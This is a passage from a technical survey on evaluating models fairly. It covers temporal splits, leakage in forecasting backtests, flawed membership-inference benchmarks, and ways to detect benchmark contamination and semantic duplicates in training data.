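| December 2019 | 0.672 | 0.621 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.636 | 0.593 | 0.043 |
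| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.617 | 0.532 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.624 | 0.537 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 | 0.099 |

The F1 of the classifier trained on earlier data fell from 0.655 to 0.473. The control's F1 also fell, by 0.121, over the same months, so much of the decline has a cause other than the age of the training data, such as harder comments. Without the control, a developer might blame age for the whole decline. The gap between the classifiers grew by only 0.061, and it widened suddenly in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic filled the comments with words missing from the earlier data.

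The control may share articles and commenters with the test set, as well as a time period. A random draw can put comments on the same article in both sets, and some of the new words that Justen and colleagues list may be usernames. Part of the gap could therefore come from this overlap. Keeping all the comments on each article in one set, as Koh and colleagues did with their comment dataset, would remove the overlap in articles.

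Testing a model on data older than its training data is a poor substitute for testing it on newer data. When Justen and colleagues divided their data into five four-month blocks and trained a classifier on each, F1 dropped by up to 0.31 on later blocks but hardly at all on earlier ones. They suggest this is because news coverage builds on older stories and keeps their vocabulary.

The standard for labeling can also change between the training and test periods. If moderators adopt stricter rules, they will reject comments they would once have accepted, so even a classifier that learned the old rules perfectly will score lower.

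### Early measurements

Justen and colleagues adapted their design from *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021), which used it to test language models on news and scientific abstracts from 2018 and 2019. The paper trained one model on text up to September 2017 and a control on an equal amount of text, some of it from the test years. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

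| Text | Share of control's training data from the test period | Perplexity, control | Perplexity, earlier data only | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| Scientific abstracts | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |
| A larger news collection | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |

The increase was largest where the control had the most text from the test period, so a control with little recent text may understate the effect of overlap. Within each collection, the increase also grew with the time between the training period and the test months. Larger models had the same problem, and a model with newer data could outperform a 60% larger model without that data.

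*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) extended the question to six tasks, including sorting news headlines and predicting deaths in hospital. Its abstract reports an average performance drop of 20% between the training years and later years. The main results show a smaller average drop of 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores, ranging from 4.0 points on satellite images to 18.5 on yearbook photographs. Yao and colleagues chose datasets on which performance fell substantially, so neither average is typical of time splits in general. Performance also did not always get worse as more time passed after the training period. Models trained on yearbook photographs up to 1970 did better on photographs from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986.

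### Tests of forecasting

The cleanest test of forecasting is to ask a model about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcomes. Because this can take months or years, researchers usually rely on backtesting, in which the model answers as if it were an earlier date. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways that later information can get into a backtest.

The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal their answers. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A backtest in 2025 can include this question only because the answer turned out to be no, since she would not have reached 100 until 2026. A model that knows the test date can infer the answer without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in this way. They recommend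 using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event have a similar fault, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Even weak classifiers were over 80% accurate on the yes/no questions in one such dataset. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

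Search engines are another source of leaks. Websites update their pages without changing the date, and comments or sidebars may contain recent news. Even when every document is old, the ranking may depend on later events. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned articles about US politics, although the date had no special political meaning until 2021.

The model's own memory is harder to restrict. *TEMPO* (2026) points out that general knowledge of later events is enough to give away an answer, even if the model never saw the question in training. Telling the model to ignore that knowledge does not work reliably, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models cannot identify which of their knowledge is too recent. That paper instead breaks the model's reasoning into separate claims and checks the date of each, while *TEMPO* trains the model to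 use only evidence from before a given date.

### Why a higher score before the cutoff does not prove leakage

A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If the model did better on the earlier questions, it may have memorized the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested this reasoning on five leading models. They used only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, so if those cutoffs are right, no model could have been trained on the outcomes. Four of the five models still did significantly better on the older half of their questions than on the newer half. A model has more information about the world near its cutoff than about the world a year later, so its forecasts get worse over time even without leakage.

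Zhang and Stadie prove that scores and dates alone cannot separate this effect from leakage. A drop after the cutoff does not prove leakage, and a flat score does not rule it out. They propose two kinds of outside reference:

- A known cutoff. Ordinary knowledge should fade gradually, whereas remembered outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden drop there suggests leakage.
- A comparison model that has not seen the outcomes. If its knowledge fades at the same rate, subtracting its change from that of the tested model leaves the effect of leakage.

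Even a partial memory can inflate a forecasting score a great deal. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. Suppose a model would honestly give a 40% chance to an event that did happen. Its error is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09. Half the information has removed three quarters of the error. In general, if b is the honest error and the memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth, the error falls by

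b × w(2 − w)

Leakage therefore matters most on questions where the honest forecast would have been badly wrong.

To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a language model on text that included invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that only one copy's reports gave the outcomes. That copy's advantage in Brier score rose from about 0.01 with one report per question to 0.063 with 64, and it had no advantage on questions without reports. With 64 reports, the advantage was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

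Scores dropped suddenly by 0.052 at the cutoff, about twice the true average inflation of 0.024. Part of the difference arose because 83% of reported outcomes were "no", so the informed copy learned to favour "no" everywhere, which lowered its scores after the cutoff. Such a drop is a sign of leakage, but subtracting it from the score may over-correct.

Zhang and Stadie then applied the methods to current models. They found no significant drop at the cutoffs of four models compared with other developers' models, but these tests could miss effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11. One of the four, GPT-5.5, did show a significant drop of 0.078 compared with forecasts that two earlier GPT-5 models made before the outcomes were known. Its drop was only 0.034 compared with other developers' models, so the evidence of leakage depends on whether the earlier GPT-5 models are a fair comparison.

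### Benchmarks with new questions

Some benchmarks avoid these problems by regularly adding new questions and testing each model only on those that appeared after its training cutoff. LiveCodeBench, for example, records the contest date of each programming problem. Zhang and Stadie used 1,055 of its problems to look for dates after which the share solved by older models dropped suddenly, relative to models with cutoffs in 2025. The newer models could have been trained on problems from both before and after each date tested, so their exposure did not change at that date.

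GPT-4o's relative score dropped by 9.0 percentage points at its cutoff, October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 points at its cutoff, April 2024. Neither model's score dropped significantly at any other date tested. This is good evidence that exposure had raised the scores on older problems.

A developer comparing two models on such a benchmark should use only questions newer than both cutoffs. Otherwise the models are tested on different questions, or one of them may have seen some of the answers. Applying this rule can leave few questions, all from a short period, and each new model with a later cutoff makes more of them unusable. Questions from a short period may depend on the same events. In a forecasting test, a model whose forecasts all assume one election result may get dozens of related questions right or wrong together, so the effective size of the test is much smaller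 than the number of questions.

### A time split that created a false result

Separating the data by time lowered scores in the examples so far, but it raised them in research on membership inference attacks. These attacks are attempts to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data, and they could help detect copyright violations or contaminated benchmarks.

To test a membership inference attack, researchers need texts that the model trained on (members) and texts that it did not (non-members). Ideally, they would divide a collection at random and train the model on one part, but training a large language model is very expensive. Many researchers instead used an existing model, with older texts as members and texts from after its training cutoff as non-members. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about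 events after 2023 as non-members.

One attack, Min-K% Prob, classifies a text as a member if even its least likely words have fairly high probabilities under the model. It had an AUC of 0.74 on WikiMIA with LLaMA-30B, which looked like evidence that the model had memorized individual texts.

Meeus and colleagues tested how well a classifier could do without using the language model. They trained it on 80% of the texts in the test set, giving it only the number of times each word appeared, and tested it on the rest. This "blind" classifier reached an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA. The most useful words included "2014", "2022" and "2023".

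Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, did the same for eight test sets, some of which had faults other than a difference in time. On WikiMIA, labeling a text a member if it mentioned no date from 2023 or later identified 52.3% of members while wrongly accepting 5% of non-members. The best published attack had identified 43.2% of members, and a blind word-count classifier identified 94.7%. The table gives AUCs for five test sets whose members and non-members differ in time. Its blind result for WikiMIA comes from Meeus and colleagues, and the other figures come from Das and colleagues.

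| Members and non-members | Best published attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA: event pages before 2017 and after 2023 | 0.839 | 0.99 |
| BookMIA: older books and books from 2023 onwards | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia articles before March 2020 and after August 2023 | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Extracts from scientific papers before July 2020 and in August 2020 | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Full scientific papers before March 2023 and in March 2023 | 0.678 | 0.723 |

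Das and colleagues had to rebuild the last test set because the original was not public. Some of the margins are tiny, but a blind method casts doubt on an attack even if it only does about as well, because the attack's score then no longer shows that the model has leaked anything about its training data.

Blind classifiers can have inflated scores too. On BookMIA, some authors had texts in both the training and test data of the blind classifier. When Das and colleagues put each author's texts in only one of the two sets, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, which is still far above chance.

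### Checking whether the attack detects membership

A high blind score shows that dates could explain an attack's success, but the attack might still detect membership. Maini, Jia and colleagues tested this in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) with the Pythia language models, which were trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The Pile's creators had set aside a random sample of the text for validation, so the training and validation texts come from the same period and dates cannot separate them. On the Pile's Wikipedia text, the AUC of Min-K% Prob was close to 0.5, compared with about 0.7 on WikiMIA.

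Maini and colleagues then kept WikiMIA's post-2023 texts but replaced its members with Wikipedia text from the Pile's validation set. The model had not trained on either group, so a true test of membership should have had an AUC of 0.5. The attack again had an AUC of about 0.7, with the older text treated as "members". This is much stronger evidence than the blind scores, because the attack separated the two periods even though neither group contained members.

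### Repairing the test

Moving the two periods closer together reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Das and colleagues examined a test set of scientific papers from February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely as the February papers to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", because OpenAI released GPT-4 that month and a computer vision conference had its submission deadline. A blind method identified 2.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, slightly more than the 2.5% identified by the best attack.

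Matching members and non-members by original publication date did not make them indistinguishable either. In the Project Gutenberg test set, where these dates were similar, the blind classifier still had an AUC of 0.997. The library had changed the standard text at the start and end of its books, so later uploads also differed in construction method. After Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last 10% of each book, the AUC fell to 0.889. The remaining cues included old-fashioned formatting and offensive words, which were less common in the later uploads.

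The Pile's random split avoids these differences. On seven parts of it, blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55. However, many validation texts overlap with training texts, so they are partly members of the training set. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia validation text also appeared in the training data. Removing the validation texts with the most overlap leaves unusual ones, which can give a blind classifier a new cue. With strict filtering, a blind classifier's AUC rose to 0.86 on computer code.

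*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) avoids both kinds of filtering bias and differences in date. Developers of some open models publish the order of the training data and copies of the model saved during training. The paper takes a Pythia model saved at step 97,000 of 143,000 and uses text from before that step as members and text from after it as non-members. The developers had removed duplicates and shuffled the data before training, so both groups have the same mix of sources, authors and dates, and differ only in whether the saved model had been trained on them.

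Blind classifiers had AUCs of 0.490 to 0.505 on this test, with a standard error of about 0.013. Six published attacks had AUCs of 0.487 to 0.513 on Pythia models of five sizes, none of them significantly above chance. These results do not rule out membership inference, since Wang and colleagues point to a more powerful attack that does work on a language model's original training data. They did not include it because they lacked the resources to train the many additional models it requires.

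### Old problems and new topics

A date after the cutoff does not guarantee that an item is new to the model. In 2026, a programming contest author may reuse a puzzle from 2015 with different names and numbers, creating a semantic duplicate that only a search of the training data for similar problems could find. The answer to a forecasting question may also be clear before the cutoff. An election with one candidate has a predictable outcome long before the vote, so a model may have read the answer even though the official result came after its cutoff.

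A later period also brings new topics and styles, so a score may change for reasons other than whether the model has seen the items. Zhang and Stadie controlled for this by giving the same items to a model with a different cutoff, but the result depended on which model they used. They found no significant leakage when they compared a Qwen model with GPT-5, which they had selected because its performance changed over time in a similar way. When they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, the estimated leakage rose to 0.055. A weak model gains little from recent knowledge, so this comparison wrongly counted the Qwen model's legitimate knowledge as leakage.

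## Finding test items that the training data already contains

A provenance record cannot show that a test item is new, because an older text by someone else may pose the same problem. To rule this out, a developer has to search the training data for the test items and their equivalents. Searches range from simple comparisons of wording to more powerful comparisons of meaning.

### Comparing wording

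An exact match compares whole items, usually after removing differences in capitals and spacing. It rarely flags an item wrongly, and it is worth running even though it misses a copy if one word has changed. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic benchmark, a set of logic puzzles, in the training data of the open language model Olmo 3. Olmo's developers had reported a ZebraLogic score and have since corrected the error. The score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% in the training stage that used the copies. It had risen more, from 18% to 28.4%, in the previous stage, where the search found no duplicates.

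N-gram overlap looks for shared sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. For example, the programming problem "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere" has ten words, and therefore three 8-word sequences, starting at "write", "a" and "function". Suppose the training data contain these texts:

| Training text | Shared 8-word sequences | Same problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise 4: Write a function to find the volume of a sphere | 3 of 3 | Yes |
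| Write a function to find the volume of a cone | 2 of 3 | No |
| Given a ball's radius, return how much space it fills | 0 of 3 | Yes |

A filter that deletes any text with a shared word sequence will delete the cone problem and keep the ball problem. Using shorter sequences produces more false matches, and using longer ones misses more real matches. The 13-word sequences that GPT-3's developers used cannot match this problem because it has only ten words.

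Some developers refine the rule, though none of the refinements described here would find the ball problem. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that PaLM's developers flagged a test item only if at least 70% of its 8-word sequences appeared in the training data, and that Llama 2's developers let matching passages differ in up to four places. *IronLLM* (2026) gave rare sequences more weight than common ones and also compared the answers.

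In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the developers searched their training data for 8-token sequences from 208 benchmarks and removed the matches for the 18 on which they report results. The highest contamination rate in any part of the data was 0.026% of documents. The paper acknowledges that the search cannot find paraphrased or translated items, so this figure covers only copied wording.

MinHash makes it practical to compare millions of texts. It estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined. A hash function gives every sequence a number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. The probability that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so the program repeats the process with many hash functions and counts how often the smallest numbers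 match.

MinHash can find a lightly edited copy of a long text, but it misses a short item inside a long document. If a 1,000-word web page quotes the sphere problem, only six of the page's 996 five-word sequences come from the problem. The similarity between the page and the problem is therefore about 0.006, far below a typical threshold of 0.8.

### Comparing meaning

An embedding search can find the ball problem. The developer uses a language model to turn every item into a vector, then retrieves the training items whose vectors are closest to each test item's. This step is not enough by itself, because texts on the same subject also have similar vectors, and no similarity threshold cleanly separates duplicates from other pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the pairs they examined with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of those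 above 0.8.

A second language model can judge whether the two items in each retrieved pair pose the same problem. This check misses duplicates that the search ranks too low to retrieve, and its results depend on how the model's instructions define a duplicate. Computing costs also limit the search. *IronLLM*'s developers used embeddings to search their fine-tuning data but only n-grams to search the much larger pretraining data.

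*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that solution fragments, discussions and synthetic data can also lead a model to the answer. A search for text that restates the question may miss them.

### Comparing distances within and between datasets

The last check compares whole datasets. The developer measures how similar each test item is to its nearest training item, and how similar each training item is to its nearest neighbor in the rest of the training set. If the test items are much closer to the training data than the training items are to one another, the two sets may share copied or paraphrased items.

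Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, applied this check to 150 questions for testing models trained on a framework of Islamic ethics. Three teams of experts had produced 2,546 different training questions, and the team leads wrote the test questions afterwards. Sencar and colleagues adjusted the vectors so that two random training questions had a similarity of about zero. These are the median similarities to the nearest training question:

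| Team | Test questions | Training questions |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Team 2 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Team 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| All | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The overall medians of 0.45 and 0.50 are evidence against large-scale copying. They also show that the test questions resemble what the same source would produce next, so this tests models on new questions about familiar topics.

Team 2's training figure is high because the team often asked the same question in several ways. These repeats can make even a contaminated test look distant by comparison, so it is better to remove them before calculating the baseline.

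A few duplicates can also have little effect on a median. None of the test questions appeared word for word in the training data, but a manual review found six that closely rephrased a training question. These six did not affect the conclusion. The experts preferred the model trained on the new examples in 51.3% of 450 judgements, or about 231, and the baseline model in 14.4%. Even if all 18 judgements on the six questions favoured the new model, removing them would still leave it preferred in 213 of 432 judgements, or 49.3%.

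### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues conducted a much larger search for semantic duplicates. They chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish its training data. They embedded a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the data from later training, and compared them with four benchmarks:

- MBPP, simple Python programming problems
- CodeForces, problems from programming contests
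- MuSR, murder mysteries that the reader has to solve
- ZebraLogic

They found no duplicates of MuSR items, and the duplicates they found for ZebraLogic were mostly exact. For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, they took 100 similar items from each of five training datasets. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each item duplicated the problem, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro checked the items that Flash flagged. An item counted as a duplicate if it posed the same task or a more general one, or if it supplied the insight needed to solve the test problem.

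When the judge examined the 100 closest items in each dataset, it found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of CodeForces problems and 100% of MBPP problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the judge's errors. The first judge identified at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces duplicates and 16.5% of the MBPP duplicates in which the training item posed a more general task. It wrongly flagged no more than 5.5% of the pairs in any category of non-duplicates.

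Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their percentages are lower bounds, but false alarms could have inflated them. The judge flagged 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. If these errors were independent, 100 unrelated pairs would produce at least one false duplicate 99% of the time. The second judge should remove many false alarms, but the published error rates are for the first. Better support for the MBPP result is that about 90% of problems had a duplicate even when the judge checked only the closest match in each dataset, which leaves much less room for false alarms. The same restriction reduced the CodeForces figure to 28.4%, although the judge flagged none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs in the hand-labelled sample.

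### What counts as a duplicate

Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model to sort 2,350 of the duplicate pairs by type:

| Relation of the training item to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same words | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Other natural or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
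| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The last row is the most debatable. One MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. Its "duplicate" is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The algorithm for the second problem also solves the first, but only after the programmer replaces each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1. A programming test might reasonably measure the ability to recognise this, among other skills. Such a pair counts as contamination if the test is used to claim that a model can devise new algorithms, but it is ordinary learning if the model is only claimed to apply known ones.

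### How little the standard filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran several developers' filters on the duplicate pairs. The table shows the share that each removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: 50 characters in common | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: 13-word sequence in common | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
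| MinHash with 13-word overlap | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All filters tested | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. The same filters would probably remove a larger share of the duplicates in raw data, because Olmo's developers had already filtered their data and would have removed many of the easiest duplicates. Even so, a developer who reports having run such filters has not ruled out semantic duplicates.

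### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether duplicates raise scores by splitting three benchmarks, MuSR, MBPP and ZebraLogic, in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or synthetic semantic duplicates of the items in one half, with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original items in both halves. The synthetic MuSR duplicates were new stories with the same logical structure, sometimes with changes that did not affect the solution. The synthetic MBPP duplicates were reworded problems with different code, and the ZebraLogic ones were puzzles with reworded, reordered or substituted clues.

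Each benchmark also had a control, a related benchmark that should improve if the model had gained a more general ability. The controls were TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Semantic duplicates (most changed) | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
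| | Similar non-duplicates | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| | All three changes | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
| | Similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9% | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| | Similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

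Spiesberger and colleagues call gains shallow generalisation when they extend to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. MuSR fits this description best. Accuracy on the unseen half rose by more than 20 points, as much as on the seen half, and the control hardly changed.

But the controls are too weak to show that the gains were shallow. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge tests science, so better puzzle-solving might not affect the score. HumanEval is the only control that closely resembles its benchmark and is well within the model's ability. After training on semantic duplicates, the HumanEval score rose by 11.7 points, more than the 7.2-point gain on the unseen half of MBPP, although both gains have wide margins of error.

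Part of the MuSR gain may come from the worked solutions. The fine-tuned models reached about 82% with solutions by GPT-4.1 mini, which itself scored 84.0% on MuSR, and about 87% with solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 91.6%. To separate the effect of duplicates from that of learning to solve this type of puzzle, one would have to train a model on new MuSR mysteries with unrelated logical structures and equally good solutions.

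The other two benchmarks were contaminated from the start. About half of ZebraLogic was in Olmo's training data, so the model had already trained on many of the "unseen" items. Every MBPP problem had a duplicate in the training data.

### Training with a realistic number of duplicates

A training set made up entirely of duplicates is unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common they are in practice. For a typical MBPP problem, about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of training items were duplicates, which is 4 in 10,000. They gave Olmo 3 and two Qwen models 10,000 ordinary training examples, then repeated the training with 500 of these replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. This table shows accuracy on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data:

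| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised the scores by 10 to 11 points compared with clean training, and all three differences were statistically significant. The Olmo result is the least convincing because there was no gain after five passes, and more than half of the final gap came from a fall in the clean model's score, from 57.4% to 51.0%. The significance tests also account only for differences between mysteries, not between training runs, and another run might have given a different result.

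The rate of duplication is realistic for MBPP but not for MuSR, since the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The synthetic duplicates keep the solution and essential reasoning of the original mystery, whereas many natural duplicates share only an algorithm. The experiment therefore shows how duplicates at this rate can affect scores, but not how much they have inflated any published score. The effect in commercial models could be smaller or larger. Spiesberger and colleagues expect more duplicates in commercial training data, partly because developers now often generate paraphrases deliberately.

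### Why deleting the duplicated items is not enough

Developers often check for inflation by dividing a benchmark into contaminated and clean items and comparing the scores. Ravaut and colleagues report that the developers of GPT-3 and PaLM found mostly small differences and concluded that contamination had little effect. But this comparison underestimates inflation if duplicates of some items also raise the score on others. When the training data included semantic duplicates of some mysteries, Qwen3.5 scored 77.6% on those mysteries and 74.7% on the others. The duplicates had raised the score on the others by 11.4 points, which the 2.9-point difference between the two groups does not show.

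Deleting the contaminated items still leaves an IID test of structure, because the clean items share a construction method with the duplicates. The same program generated all of the MuSR mysteries, so a model trained on versions of half of them has also been trained on the structure of the rest.

A developer who wants to claim OOD generalisation should remove duplicates of every benchmark item from the training data and test on a second benchmark built by a different method. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend choosing a second benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. If the score rises only on the first benchmark, the improvement may be specific to its format.

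### Pretraining as an unseen training set

Most models are pretrained on a huge general dataset before a developer fine-tunes them. The developer can therefore keep the fine-tuning data completely separate from the test data and still test on material that was in the pretraining data.

In DomainBed, a set of image benchmarks introduced by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, researchers fine-tune a model on some kinds of images, such as paintings and cartoons, and test it on another, such as photographs. But the usual starting model has already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

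Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, investigated whether test scores came from pretraining or fine-tuning. They compared training the whole network with training only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. On OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles, training only the last layer gave higher average accuracy (67.9% against 65.5%). On PACS, which also has four styles, the two methods were about equal on photographs (97.7% and 97.4%), but training the whole network was far better on sketches (77.1% against 45.9%), the PACS style least like ImageNet.

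Yu and colleagues conclude that pretraining leaks information about the test data, and recommend starting from a model that was pretrained without labels or not pretrained at all. With one such model, training the whole network on OfficeHome gave 57.3%, and training only the last layer gave 43.4%. This reversal is weaker evidence of leakage than it seems, because features learned without labels may need more adjustment before they can separate the classes, and fine-tuning can damage good features even if those features were learned from unrelated images.

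In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) started with a model that had learned to match images with captions. This let them give each test image an "alignment score", which measures how closely the model matched the image to its correct label before fine-tuning. They removed images with very low scores, which were often mislabelled, and images with very high scores, which often contained the label as text. They then split the rest at a score of 0.21.

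| Method | Aligned with pretraining | Not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary training | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| MIRO + MPA, a combination of older methods | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood, the best single method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on all domains, including the test one | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Poorly aligned images are harder in general, since even the model trained on the test domain scored 15.2 points lower on them. But CLIPood also fell further behind that model on them, by 18.7 points compared with 6.3 on aligned images. CLIPood gained 9.0 points over the starting model on the poorly aligned images, about a third of what training on the test domain added, and 5.7 points on the aligned ones, almost half.

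The alignment score measures what the model has learned rather than what its pretraining data contained. An image may score high because it is easy, even if the data contained nothing similar. Teterwak and colleagues chose the 0.21 threshold because accuracy started to improve there, which made a large difference in accuracy between the two groups more likely. Each image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data predicted accuracy less well than the alignment score did. The split helps separate what fine-tuning adds from what the model could already do, but it does not identify contaminated images.

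### Copies of test images

Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched for test images in LAION, a pretraining collection of about 400 million images from the web. They counted two images as identical if their embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.98, and near-identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98. LAION contained matches for 10.67% of test images from OpenImages, 4.64% from ImageNet and 1.81% from Flickr30k. The true shares may be much higher, because a threshold of 0.95 matched only 16% of images to their originals after Ramos and colleagues cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered them.

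A model pretrained on LAION correctly classified 67.7% of the ImageNet images that had a near-identical match in LAION, compared with 53.5% of those with no identical or near-identical match. Some of this difference may be because images that appear repeatedly on the web are typical and easy to recognise. Removing the 2,281 near-identical images from the 50,000-image test set would lower accuracy by only 0.64 points, though the gain from leakage could differ between models whose training datasets contain different amounts of it.

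Copies can also lower a score. ImageNet's training set contained identical copies of 789 validation images, but the labels differed for 778 of them. A standard network was right on only 29.2% of those 778 images, and on all 11 with matching labels. Removing all 789 from the validation set raised its accuracy from 80.4% to 81.2%.

### When the training data are secret

Developers of commercial models rarely release their training data and say little about how they filter it. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and found that every named method compared wording. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned comparing meaning, and it gave no details.

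Outsiders can still run some checks, depending on their access to the model:

- With text output only, they can compare scores on a benchmark's official training and test sets. A model that has legitimately trained on the first should do at least as well there as on the second. If it does clearly better on the test set, it may have trained on the test items, although these may also be easier.
- If the model also reports word probabilities, they can use membership inference, with the problems described in the previous section. These methods mostly look for a particular text, so they are unlikely to detect semantic duplicates.
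- With the model's weights, they can fine-tune one copy with duplicates and another without, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with Qwen. Any earlier exposure affects both copies, so the difference shows how much the added duplicates raise the score. It doesn't show how many duplicates were there before.

A sudden improvement between versions of a model is hard to interpret. Ravaut and colleagues describe a test in which ChatGPT's F1 score on a 2016 dataset rose by 12.5 points in two months. The newer version may have been trained on the dataset or on users' questions about it, but it may also have been a better model.

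The most reliable option is to write new items after the model's release and keep them private, but even these can duplicate older problems or share their format. If MuSR's program generated new mysteries today, a model trained on the old ones could still have an unfair advantage, so the new items should also come from a different construction method. A developer who fine-tunes a closed model should report its test scores from before and after fine-tuning, so that readers can see how much of the result predates the fine-tuning.

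## Testing for cues that training and test data share

A search for duplicates compares individual items, so it can miss a cue that both datasets share. To find such a cue, a developer can train a model on information that should not be enough for the task and check whether the model can do the task anyway.

### Different datasets can share a cue

Developers sometimes check an OOD test by training a classifier to tell the training items from the test items. A high score only proves that the datasets differ, which is what an OOD test intends. It does not show whether they share a cue. Suppose the training data for a classifier of harmful requests are forum posts, and the developer considers three test sets:

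| Test set | Can a classifier tell it from the training data? | Does length predict the label in both? |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, with harmful requests longer only in the training data | Yes | No |
| Emails, with harmful requests longer in both datasets | Yes | Yes |
| Forum posts from a random split, with harmful requests longer in both datasets | No | Yes |

The second and third test sets can both inflate the score, although only the third looks like the training data.

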